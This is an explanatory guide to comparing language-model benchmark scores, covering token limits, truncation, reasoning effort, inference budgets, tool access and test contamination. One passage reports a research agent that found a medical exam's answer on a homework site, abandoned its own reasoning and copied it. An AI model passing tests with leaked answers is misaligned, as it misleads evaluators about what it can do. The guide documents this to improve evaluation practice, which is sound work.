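In his own example, which has no variance within questions, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions. A and B's exam has more variance, so detecting the same difference would take about 2,000. With 500 questions, the evaluator had about a 65% chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points.

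If half the variance is again within questions, sampling five answers per question would reduce the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point lead from 2,000 to about 1,200. Each model would then produce 6,000 answers instead of 2,000. The evaluator can compare the cost of writing 800 more questions with the cost of generating 4,000 more answers from each model.

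## Setting the token limit and the reasoning effort

Adding questions makes the estimate of A's lead more precise, but it can't correct an error that affects one model more than the other in every run. The shared limit of 4,096 tokens may cause such an error. Suppose the evaluator checks the logs of the invented exam and finds that 10 of A's answers and 60 of B's hit the limit before reaching a conclusion, and that the grading program marked all 70 wrong.

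Some of those answers would have been right with more room. If the share is 60% for both models, A gains 6 correct answers and B gains 36:

| | Reported score | Truncated answers | Right with more room | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 355 (71%) | 10 | 6 | 361 (72.2%) |
| Model B | 330 (66%) | 60 | 36 | 366 (73.2%) |

A goes from leading B by 5 points to trailing it by 1. The 1-point gap is too small to show that B is better, but the exam no longer supports the claim that A is better.

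The 60% is a guess. If a share p of each model's truncated answers would have been right, A's lead in questions is

(355 + 10p) − (330 + 60p) = 25 − 50p

B therefore scores higher than A if p is above one half. Without an assumption about p, A's corrected score could be anywhere from 71% to 73%, and B's from 66% to 78%.

Leaving out the truncated answers would give A a score of 355 out of 490, or 72.4%, and B a score of 330 out of 440, or 75%. This comparison is still unreliable because models tend to write more on harder questions, so the exclusion probably removes more hard questions from B's exam than from A's.

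### Why the same limit gives models different amounts of room

A developer can change a model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between versions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same input could take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6, depending on the content. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* describes a tool for checking this on any text. According to Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, he measured a 46% increase on the model's own system prompt, so the ratio can exceed 1.35.

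If one model needs 1.35 times as many tokens as another to encode the same text, a 4,096-token limit on the first holds as much text as a 3,034-token limit on the second. At 1.46 times, the equivalent is about 2,800 tokens. The ratio varies with the content, so an evaluator converting a limit between models should count the tokens in typical exam answers.

Thinking usually takes up much more of the limit than a change of tokeniser does. Anthropic and OpenAI both count thinking towards the limit. If a request doesn't mention thinking, Claude Opus 4.8 answers without it, whereas Opus 5 thinks first. So if an evaluator runs an old script on both models and changes only the model's name, Opus 4.8 can use the whole limit for its answer, but Opus 5 can use only what remains after thinking.

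Reasoning models also differ in how much they write. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six of them with limits from 1,000 to 256,000 tokens. At the highest limit, which in practice constrained none of them, Gemini 3 Flash used 4,844 tokens on average and Qwen 3.6 Plus used 18,099. Models that wrote less without a limit tended to lose less accuracy under a tight one. The amount they wrote without a limit predicted this loss better than their accuracy without a limit did.

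A tight shared limit therefore favours concise models. Someone who pays by the token may want to reward conciseness, but it is different from the ability to solve the problem. The limit also doesn't make a model more concise, because the software normally enforces it without giving the model any information about how much room is left.

### Detecting truncation

The size of the effect is clearest when only the token limit changes. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school math problems.

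| Token limit | Correct answers | Responses that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The share of responses that reached the token limit shows that the limit caused most of the failures behind the score of 51.55%. Without that share, a reader might conclude that the model fails half of all grade-school problems.

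The evaluator can find that share from the stop reason, a field that most services return with each response. Many set it to "length" if the response reached the limit and "stop" if it ended by itself. The harness should save this field for every answer, and the report should give the share for each model separately. In the invented exam, the share was 2% for A and 12% for B, a difference that an average of 7% over both models would hide.

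An empty answer is another warning sign, because it can mean that thinking used up the whole limit. But a response with no final answer can still be marked correct. When Verma turned on thinking with a limit of 256 tokens, every response reached the limit and the average answer length was zero, yet the score was 8.4%. The grading program probably found the right number in some of the unfinished reasoning.

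A safety filter can also cause an empty answer. When it declines a request to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". A harness that keeps only the text may record both refusals and truncated responses as wrong answers. A higher token limit could help with truncated responses but not with refusals.

If a router or harness has discarded the stop reasons, the evaluator can plot the response lengths. Normally, few responses are near the high end of the range, so a cluster at exactly 4,096 tokens means that the limit cut responses off. Some of these responses may be stuck in loops, which are more common at temperature zero for some models. A higher limit would only prolong the loops. Reading a few of the truncated responses is usually enough to identify them.

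The share of responses that reach the token limit has to be measured on the same test as the score. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gave eight models a limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of any model's responses reached it. On AIME problems, the share was 7–11% for the four reasoning models and 0.3–7% for the others. An evaluator who had checked the limit only on MATH-500 would have wrongly assumed that it was high enough for AIME.

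### How the leading model changes with the limit

The reversal in the invented exam also happens with real models. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four open models with greedy decoding at seven token limits. Besides GSM8K and MATH-500, it used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The table shows the leading model and its score at four of the limits.

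| Token limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Llama-3.3 70B, 62.4% | Llama-3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama-3 8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 49.4% | Llama-3 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 63.3% | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model leads at 512 tokens, and two others overtake it by 4,096. Some changes of leader are uncertain, because at 4,096 tokens Llama-3.3 70B is 1 point behind on GPQA-Diamond and 4 points behind on MATH-500, and neither gap is statistically significant.

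Even 4,096 tokens was far too few for the fourth model, Qwen-3 32B, which generates reasoning before its answer. It reached the limit on 59.7% of GPQA-Diamond questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.3 70B. When the researchers counted only the MATH-500 problems that all four models had finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7%. Scoring only the questions that every model finished is fairer than letting each model drop its own unfinished ones, but it can leave few questions, and probably easy ones. On GPQA-Diamond, only 71 of the 198 questions remained, and GPT-OSS 20B still beat Qwen-3 32B on them by 85.9% to 64.8%.

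Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that models sometimes lost a correct answer when the token limit rose. Even after they excluded truncated responses, Llama-3 8B did this on 19.1% of GPQA-Diamond questions. They attribute it to overthinking, but that is hard to reconcile with greedy decoding. If the server's output is repeatable, a response that ends by itself within 1,024 tokens will be word for word the same with a limit of 4,096, so its score can't change. Variation between runs on the server is a more likely cause. It would also explain why different models mostly lost answers on different questions.

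### Choosing a limit

Verma recommends choosing a limit by raising it on a separate set of questions until almost no responses reach it and the score stops rising. *DiffAdapt* (2025) took a similar approach. It ran each model with a generous limit of about 32,000 tokens, then set the final limit to the rounded length of the longest response. For Qwen3-4B, this gave 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024, so a limit copied from one test to the other would have been far too low or needlessly high.

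In a comparison, the evaluator can do this for every model and give them all the highest limit that any of them needs. Providers charge for the tokens a model generates, so a high limit adds little to the cost of models that finish early. The main expense comes from responses that loop. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so a 64,000-token response costs $1.28.

Providers' advice suggests how much room current models need. Anthropic recommends starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. DeepSeek recommends a maximum output of 384K tokens (393,216) for V4 Pro at high and max effort, according to the copy of its documentation in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*. That is 96 times the limit in the invented exam. The context on an evaluator's own server must be at least that long too, because output at maximum effort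 may otherwise be truncated, according to vLLM.

Omitting the limit from a request can be worse than choosing a poor one. EmpirioLabs' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a reseller's documentation for the same model, lists a default limit of 4,096 output tokens and a default thinking allowance of 32,768. If thinking counts towards the output limit on this service, as it usually does, the model could reach that limit on a hard question long before it uses up its thinking allowance.

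A low limit is still the right choice when the product will have one. If a customer service system cuts every reply off at 500 tokens, a model that needs 2,000 will give users incomplete replies, and the test should count those as failures. The evaluator should then describe the result as a score within 500 tokens. In a refusal test, a low limit can cut a model off before it has complied with the request.

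### Reasoning effort has no common unit

Once every model has enough room, its reasoning effort largely determines how much of that room it uses. Because each developer defines its own levels, setting every model to "high" doesn't equalise their thinking. Documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Kimi gives these options:

| Model | Effort levels | Default | Can thinking be turned off? |
|---|---|---|---|
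| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| Kimi K3 | low, high, max | max | No |

An evaluator who leaves reasoning effort at the default would run Kimi K3 at its highest level and GPT-6.1 Sol at the second-lowest of its five levels. Choosing "medium" for every model would exclude Kimi K3, which has no such level. Turning thinking off for every model would exclude three of the five models.

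Effort labels change meaning between versions of the same model. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at xhigh and max, so a script that sets both models to "high" probably gives Opus 5.5 more thinking. A script that sets no level uses the defaults, which are high for Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5. Anthropic advises customers to test the levels again when they change models.

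Levels can also disappear or change names. OpenAI tells customers who used "minimal" on older models to start with "low" on GPT-6 and compare the results. EmpirioLabs lists "medium" as the default effort for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but vLLM lists the model's levels as low, high and max. An evaluator should therefore record the average number of thinking tokens at each level. Providers usually report token counts for billing even when they hide the thinking text.

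### Matching by label, tokens or cost

Suppose the evaluator runs the invented exam again at three effort levels, with a token limit high enough that no response reaches it. Model A costs $20 per million output tokens and Model B costs $5.

| | Score | Average output tokens per question | Output cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 68% | 500 | $10 |
| A, medium | 72% | 1,200 | $24 |
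| A, high | 75% | 4,000 | $80 |
| B, low | 67% | 1,200 | $6 |
| B, medium | 73% | 2,400 | $12 |
| B, high | 76% | 8,000 | $40 |

The same scores give different leads depending on which effort settings are paired. When settings are matched by label, A leads by 1 point at low effort, and B leads by 1 point at medium and high. Matching by tokens pairs A at medium with B at low, which both average 1,200 tokens, and A leads by 5 points. Matching by cost pairs A at low with B at medium, which cost $10 and $12, and B leads by 5 points.

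Matching models by effort label is the easiest method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. It suits someone who will set the product to "medium" and wants to know how it will perform. Matching by tokens shows which model needs less text to reach an answer, though only approximately, because tokenisers differ. A large model also uses more computing per token than a small one. A cost comparison should include input tokens and any truncated or failed responses.

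The evaluator can publish the whole table, or plot score against tokens and against cost, instead of choosing one pair. In this example, B reaches any score from 68% to 75% at a lower cost than A. A reader with a budget can find the relevant part of the curve and see whether a model was still improving at the highest level.

Running the test at every effort level multiplies the compute it needs. *LLM Complexity* (2026) draws a curve with less compute. The model reasons once, for up to 16,000 tokens, and the researchers cut that reasoning off at different points from 1,000 tokens upwards, each time asking the model to answer from what it has so far. Because every point comes from the same reasoning, random differences between runs don't distort the curve. The method doesn't work with models that hide their thinking tokens.

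Interrupted reasoning can also be worse than none. *Broken Chains* (2026) cut DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning at half the usual length, and the model got 17% of answers right, compared with 53% when it answered without reasoning. At 30% of the usual length, a Grok model still scored 80–90%, while OpenAI's scored 10–27%. A curve drawn from interrupted reasoning may understate what some models can do with few tokens, because an interrupted model can't plan a short solution as it could at low effort.

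### Scores at budgets of millions of tokens

On tasks that take many steps, the relevant budget covers a whole attempt rather than a single response. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government.

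Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the harness reported whether each submission was correct, and in the other it only acknowledged receipt. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the harness summarised old messages when the context grew long. The budgets count all of the model's input and output, so they aren't comparable with a limit on one response. The gains below are averages over the six models and both conditions.

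| Benchmark | Typical budget in earlier tests | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
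| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The token budget on HealthBench grew more than 600-fold, so the small gain there is good evidence that more tokens don't help much, at least with this harness. The small gain on TerminalBench is weaker evidence, because the budget grew by less than half and all six models were still improving at the end. FrontierMath's gain was measured on only 12 problems.

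AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests show a similar pattern. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, three of five models were still improving.

The study reports how closely scores followed release dates, though not the ranking at each budget. Its measure is a rank correlation, which equals 1 if newer models always score higher and 0 if there is no tendency. At the largest budgets, the correlation was 0.94 on the hacking exercises, 0.87 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.07 on HealthBench. On the first three, newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens and often began to succeed at smaller budgets. A small budget therefore probably understated their lead more often than it reversed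 the order.

Part of the gain comes from extra submissions. An attempt counted as successful if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they weren't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Someone who can't check the answers would therefore get less from a large budget than the main results suggest.

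Scores also depend on how the token budget is divided among attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 41.7% of questions on average, while ten shorter attempts with the same total number of tokens solved 60.6% at least once. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same change raised the figure only from 67.3% to 70.1%. Two evaluators could therefore both report a budget of 5 million tokens and get very different scores.

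Readers often can't find out what token budget a published score used. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 papers, model announcements and leaderboards that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token budget. They recommend comparing old and new models at the same budgets over a wide range, and reporting how many submissions each model could make and what feedback it received.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

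In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes hard enough. Critics replied that the test had partly measured the token limit.

"The Illusion of Thinking" used four kinds of puzzle that can be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the small puzzles, but their scores were close to zero by ten disks.

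Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The reply argued that the required lists were too long for the limit of 64,000 tokens, and that models sometimes stated that they were stopping to save space. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained errors, but the objection is easy to check. If each move takes about ten tokens, the lists have these lengths:

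| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 or more disks, a complete answer would not fit within the token limit, so a score of zero is not evidence about reasoning. With ten disks, the list of moves takes up about a sixth of the limit, and the models were already failing. The limit therefore explains the results for the largest puzzles, but not why the models began failing on smaller ones.

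The reply also pointed out that some of the other puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three people. The test had counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors.

Several of the Apple researchers' findings hold despite both objections. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed on a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, although it could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31.

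These findings still don't show that reasoning suddenly breaks down. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete 255 moves without a mistake in 77% of attempts and 1,023 moves in 36%. At 99% per move, the figures are about 8% and almost zero. If only a perfect list counts as correct, scores can therefore fall steeply even when the model is equally reliable on every move.

Lawsen's reply reported that models did well on 15 disks when they could write a short program that prints the moves. This avoids the length problem, but it tests whether a model knows a famous algorithm, not whether it can carry out thousands of steps correctly.

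Later in 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the puzzles. When models gave the Tower of Hanoi solution a few steps at a time, so that no single response had to be long, they still had trouble at around eight disks. But they succeeded on solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. The Tower of Hanoi result supports the claim that the models had a real weakness, while the River Crossing result shows that the original test badly underestimated them on that puzzle.

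An evaluator can avoid both problems before running a test like this. A simple program can confirm that each puzzle has a solution and count the tokens in its shortest complete answer. The evaluator can then leave out any puzzle whose answer would not leave room for thinking within the token limit.

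## Running the comparison without tools

A model that can write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi can't run it if the evaluator provides no tools. Models A and B took the invented exam under that condition. "No tools" usually rules out more than web search:

| What the evaluator leaves out | What the model has to do instead |
|---|---|
| Web search | Recall the fact from training, or guess |
| Running code | Do the calculation in its thinking tokens |
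| Files | Work with whatever fits in the prompt |
| Memory (notes saved from earlier conversations) | Start each question afresh |
| Context management (summarising or dropping old messages) | Finish within one response |

Without tools, a model still has what it learned in training and whatever it can work out in its thinking tokens. A model that can run code can multiply 4,817 by 3,926 with one line. Without tools, it can calculate 4,817 × 4,000 = 19,268,000, subtract 4,817 × 74 = 356,458 and get 18,911,542. That takes a few dozen tokens, but harder calculations take thousands, so a low token limit or low reasoning effort probably lowers a model's score more when it has no tools.

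### Why evaluators leave tools out

The main reason to run the comparison without tools is that a model with web search may find the answers online. Copies of public tests circulate on data-sharing sites, exam-preparation sites and forums. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was reasoning through a medical question when it found the answer on Chegg, a homework site. The agent abandoned its own reasoning and gave the answer from the page.

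They ran this agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical tests with search on and off. They also checked which of the pages it opened contained both the question and the answer. The table shows four of the tests:

| Test | Score, search off | Score, search on | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 of 2,089 (24%) |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 of 2,450 (1%) |
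| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 of 1,273 (3%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 of 149 (2%) |

Most of the improvement seems to come from real research. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points although the agent found leaked answers to only 1% of the questions. Even on MedMCQA, an older test with many copies online, the agent scored about 85% on the questions without a detected leak, 12 points above its overall score with search off. The detection program missed about one leak in six when the researchers checked it on another test, so the true shares of leaked questions may be slightly higher.

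Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4 points on Humanity's Last Exam. That matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the questions whose search results contained no suspicious links, such as links to data-sharing or exam sites (20.8%). But the two groups may not be equally hard, and three leaked answers can add at most 2 points to a score on 149 questions.

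A leak also has little effect on the score if the model can already answer the question without it. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

Leaving out search also prevents a better search engine from raising a model's score. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, retrieved no leaked answers to the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test made from PubMed articles. Leakage through the same search engine can therefore vary widely between tests.

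Tests without search are also easier to repeat. Web pages and search rankings change, so an agent given the same test a month later may find different pages, including newly posted answers.

Turning search off doesn't remove answers that a model learned in training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model's knowledge extends to May 2026, more than a year after the questions in Humanity's Last Exam became public.

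### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests. Their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the exam's 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities.

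In August 2026, DeepSeek published HLE scores with and without tools in its model card for V4-Pro-0813. The gains in the last column are calculated from the two scores.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 56.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40.5 | 54.7 | 14.2 |
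| DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (preview) | 37.7 | 48.2 | 10.5 |

V4-Pro-0813 moves from fourth place to second when tools are allowed. It trails Opus 4.8 by 7.1 points without tools and leads by 2.1 with them. If all the scores come from the full 2,500 questions, the unpaired 95% interval for that lead is about −0.6 to 4.8 points. The table is therefore good evidence that tools closed the gap, but weaker evidence that V4-Pro-0813 overtook Opus 4.8.

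However, the scores may not come from the same questions. V4-Pro-0813 accepts only text, according to NVIDIA's page for the model, and some HLE questions include images. DeepSeek presumably tested it on the text-only questions, but doesn't specify in its notes which set the rival models' scores come from. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix scores from the full and text-only sets. Mixing them would make the gaps between models unreliable, but each model's gain from tools would still be meaningful if both its runs used the same questions.

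DeepSeek also doesn't specify which tools the models had on HLE. Its notes on harness, effort and temperature cover only the coding tasks. The Fable 5 column is labeled "w/ fallback", which suggests another model answered the requests Fable 5 declined.

DeepSeek had an interest in the result, and independent confirmation is hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* repeats DeepSeek's HLE scores but labels them as vendor-reported. Scale AI's official leaderboard tests models without tools, so it can't confirm the change in order. Wang and colleagues found a 9-point gain from tools on HLE's medical questions. This is independent evidence that tools can add this much, but it comes from a different model, so it can't confirm the change either.

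Filling the gap with scores from different sources would introduce other differences. Scale AI's leaderboard uses OpenAI's o3-mini to grade answers, according to LLM Reference's *HLE No Tools*. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Claude Mythos Preview's answers. The difference between a Scale AI score and an Anthropic score would therefore include any disagreement between the graders.

### Why tools help some models more than others

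In DeepSeek's table, V4-Pro-0813's gain from tools equals 30% of the questions it missed without them, while Opus 4.8's equals only 16%. So the fact that high-scoring models have fewer wrong answers left to correct doesn't explain the pattern of gains.

Training is a more likely explanation. V4-Pro-0813 has the same basic structure as the V4-Pro preview, and DeepSeek describes the newer version's agentic abilities as greatly improved. Between the two versions, the score without tools rose by 5.0 points and the score with tools by 11.8. An evaluator who tested both versions only without tools would have missed more than half of the 11.8-point improvement.

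A model may also be better with the tools it knows from training. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 invented extra fields when they called the file-editing tool in Pi, a harness that Anthropic did not make. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake. The newer ones may have learned to use a different editing tool in training, which would explain the errors. Giving every model the same unfamiliar tool therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test.

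Models also differ in how readily they use tools. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 differ in when they call a tool. The effect on a score can be large. If searching raises a model's chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, a model that searches on 80% of questions gains 16 points overall, and one that searches on 30% gains 6, even though they are equally good at searching.

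When a model scores higher with tools, part of the gain may come from something else that changed at the same time. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of the test, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with them. In the run with tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code, but the harness also summarised its context every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget alone can add many points on HLE, so some of the 7.9-point gain may come from the extra tokens.

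### Three claims that rest on scores without tools

The narrowest claim is that one model knows more or reasons better than another without help. A higher no-tools score supports this for the kind of question on the test, if both models had enough tokens and had not learned the answers in training. The score can't separate knowledge from reasoning. For example, a model might miss a chemistry question because it didn't know a fact or because it made a mistake in the calculation.

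A model tested without tools may also benefit from earlier training with them. With search turned off, Tongyi DeepResearch scored higher than Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model its developers built it from, on all six of Wang and colleagues' tests. On MedXpertQA, the scores were 28.5% and 21.8%. Its developers' work to make it a better research agent seems to have improved its unaided answers too.

The HLE score without tools can mislead readers, who often take it as evidence that a model will be more useful at work. In DeepSeek's table, V4-Flash-0731 and the V4-Pro preview differ by 0.1 points on HLE without tools but score 54.4 and 12.8 on DeepSWE, a test of programming with tools. The table's eight models do rank similarly on the two tests (the rank correlation is 0.90), which offers some support for the readers' inference, but four of the eight are versions of DeepSeek V4.

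A company choosing between those two models for programming would learn almost nothing from the no-tools score, although such scores can help rule out models that are far behind.

The most serious mistake is to treat a no-tools score as an upper bound on a dangerous capability. An attacker can add search, code and a better harness, and running without tools is only one of the possible settings:

highest score over all settings ≥ score without tools

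A high score without tools is therefore a good reason for concern, but a low one is a poor reason for reassurance.

The difference between the two sides of this inequality can be large. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that in late 2024, the best harnesses from outside developers raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a test of software problems, by almost 40% compared with the strongest models in a very simple harness. The simple harness already let models take actions, so the difference from no tools at all would probably have been larger. Until the gap between the two kinds of harness began to narrow, even a new generation of models in the simple harness did not match the previous generation's best agent.

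The convergence might mean that current models need less help from a harness. The UK AI Security Institute warns that scores could also be approaching the top of the benchmark, or harness developers could need time to catch up with new models. The institute acknowledges that its tests may underestimate the most that models can do, and its later tests with larger token budgets support this. Opus 4.6's jump on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a specialised harness is an extreme example of what a harness can add.

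Some biology tasks are possible only with tools, so a no-tools test can't measure them. The UK AI Security Institute gave models web search and bioinformatics software to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the sequences they needed in online databases but still had trouble completing a whole design. Without search, a model would have to recall long sequences letter by letter, and failing at that would indicate little about what it could do with a database.

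Developers differ in how much they disclose about the tools and number of attempts allowed in their tests. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, compared what seven companies had reported about their dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic and OpenAI named specific tools for several tests and gave the number of attempts. Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu reported no such tests.

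The number of attempts matters as much as the tools. On hacking exercises, Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and OpenAI did the same with 12. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 79% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts (1 − 0.95^30) and a 46% chance in 12. Scoring this way suits a test of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but the result isn't comparable to a score from single attempts.

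### Checking that the model really had no tools

An evaluator who leaves tools out of the request may still be testing a system that has them. Client-side tools run in the evaluator's own software, so they can't run if the harness doesn't include them. The provider runs server-side tools, such as search or code execution, before it returns the response. Anthropic offers both kinds. Chat products often search by default, and a router might add search to a request, so an evaluator should test through the provider's API and check the documentation to confirm that server-side tools are off unless requested.

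As a second check, the evaluator can look for tool calls in the saved responses, where services normally mark them as separate items, and for the separate charges that services often add for searches.

A few questions can also reveal hidden tools. If a model correctly describes several unpredictable events from the past week, it almost certainly has access to search. To test for a code tool, the evaluator can ask for the SHA-256 checksum of a random string, which a program calculates instantly but a model without one would need thousands of exact steps to work out. A short response with the correct checksum suggests that the model used a code tool. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it has none, because a model may have a tool and not use it.

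Some products run several attempts in parallel and combine them into one answer. This gives a model help that the others lack, even though it isn't a tool in the usual sense. If a model has a 0.6 chance of getting each true/false question right, taking the majority answer from nine independent attempts raises that to 0.73. LLM Reference's *HLE Pro Compute* lists GPT-5.5 Pro's HLE score of 57.2 separately from ordinary scores with tools because OpenAI's Pro mode uses extra parallel computing. Wang and colleagues report that Grok 4 Heavy, which also runs several agents at once, reached 44.4% on HLE, compared with 38.6% for Grok 4 with web access and 25.4% without it. The evaluator should look for names such as "Pro" and "Heavy", and ask the provider if the documentation is unclear.

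### Tool calls that nobody runs

Models trained to use tools sometimes try to call one even when that can't work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that, with thinking disabled, the model occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text in its answer. The response ends normally, but the call never runs. This happens most often in work that relies heavily on tools, such as search. Anthropic describes it for requests that include tools, so the evaluator has to measure how often it happens without them.

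In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models that had no tools. They wrote 296 requests that each needed a particular tool, such as a request for the current time in a named village, and counted how often a model invented the tool. For example, a model might make up a clock function and the time it returned.

| Model | Share of requests with an invented tool |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% |
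| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training to call tools without thinking first | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training to think and then call tools | 90.2% |

Thinking made Qwen3-32B invent tools slightly more often, but the difference was only 11 requests. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's recommendation of thinking as the main way to avoid misplaced calls, because writing a real call in the wrong place is a different error from inventing a tool. Rates should be lower on an ordinary exam, because all the models in the table are small by current standards and exam questions rarely need a tool as much as a request for the time does.

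Even a low rate of attempted tool calls can affect a close comparison. If model B wrote a search call instead of an answer on 12 of the 500 exam questions, it would lose up to 2.4 points, about half of A's lead. An automatic grader will mark most of these responses wrong, which is correct if the claim is about what users will get from the model without tools. If the claim is about what B knows, the 12 responses are missing data. The evaluator should search the answers for tool calls, report the number for each model, and show the scores without those questions.

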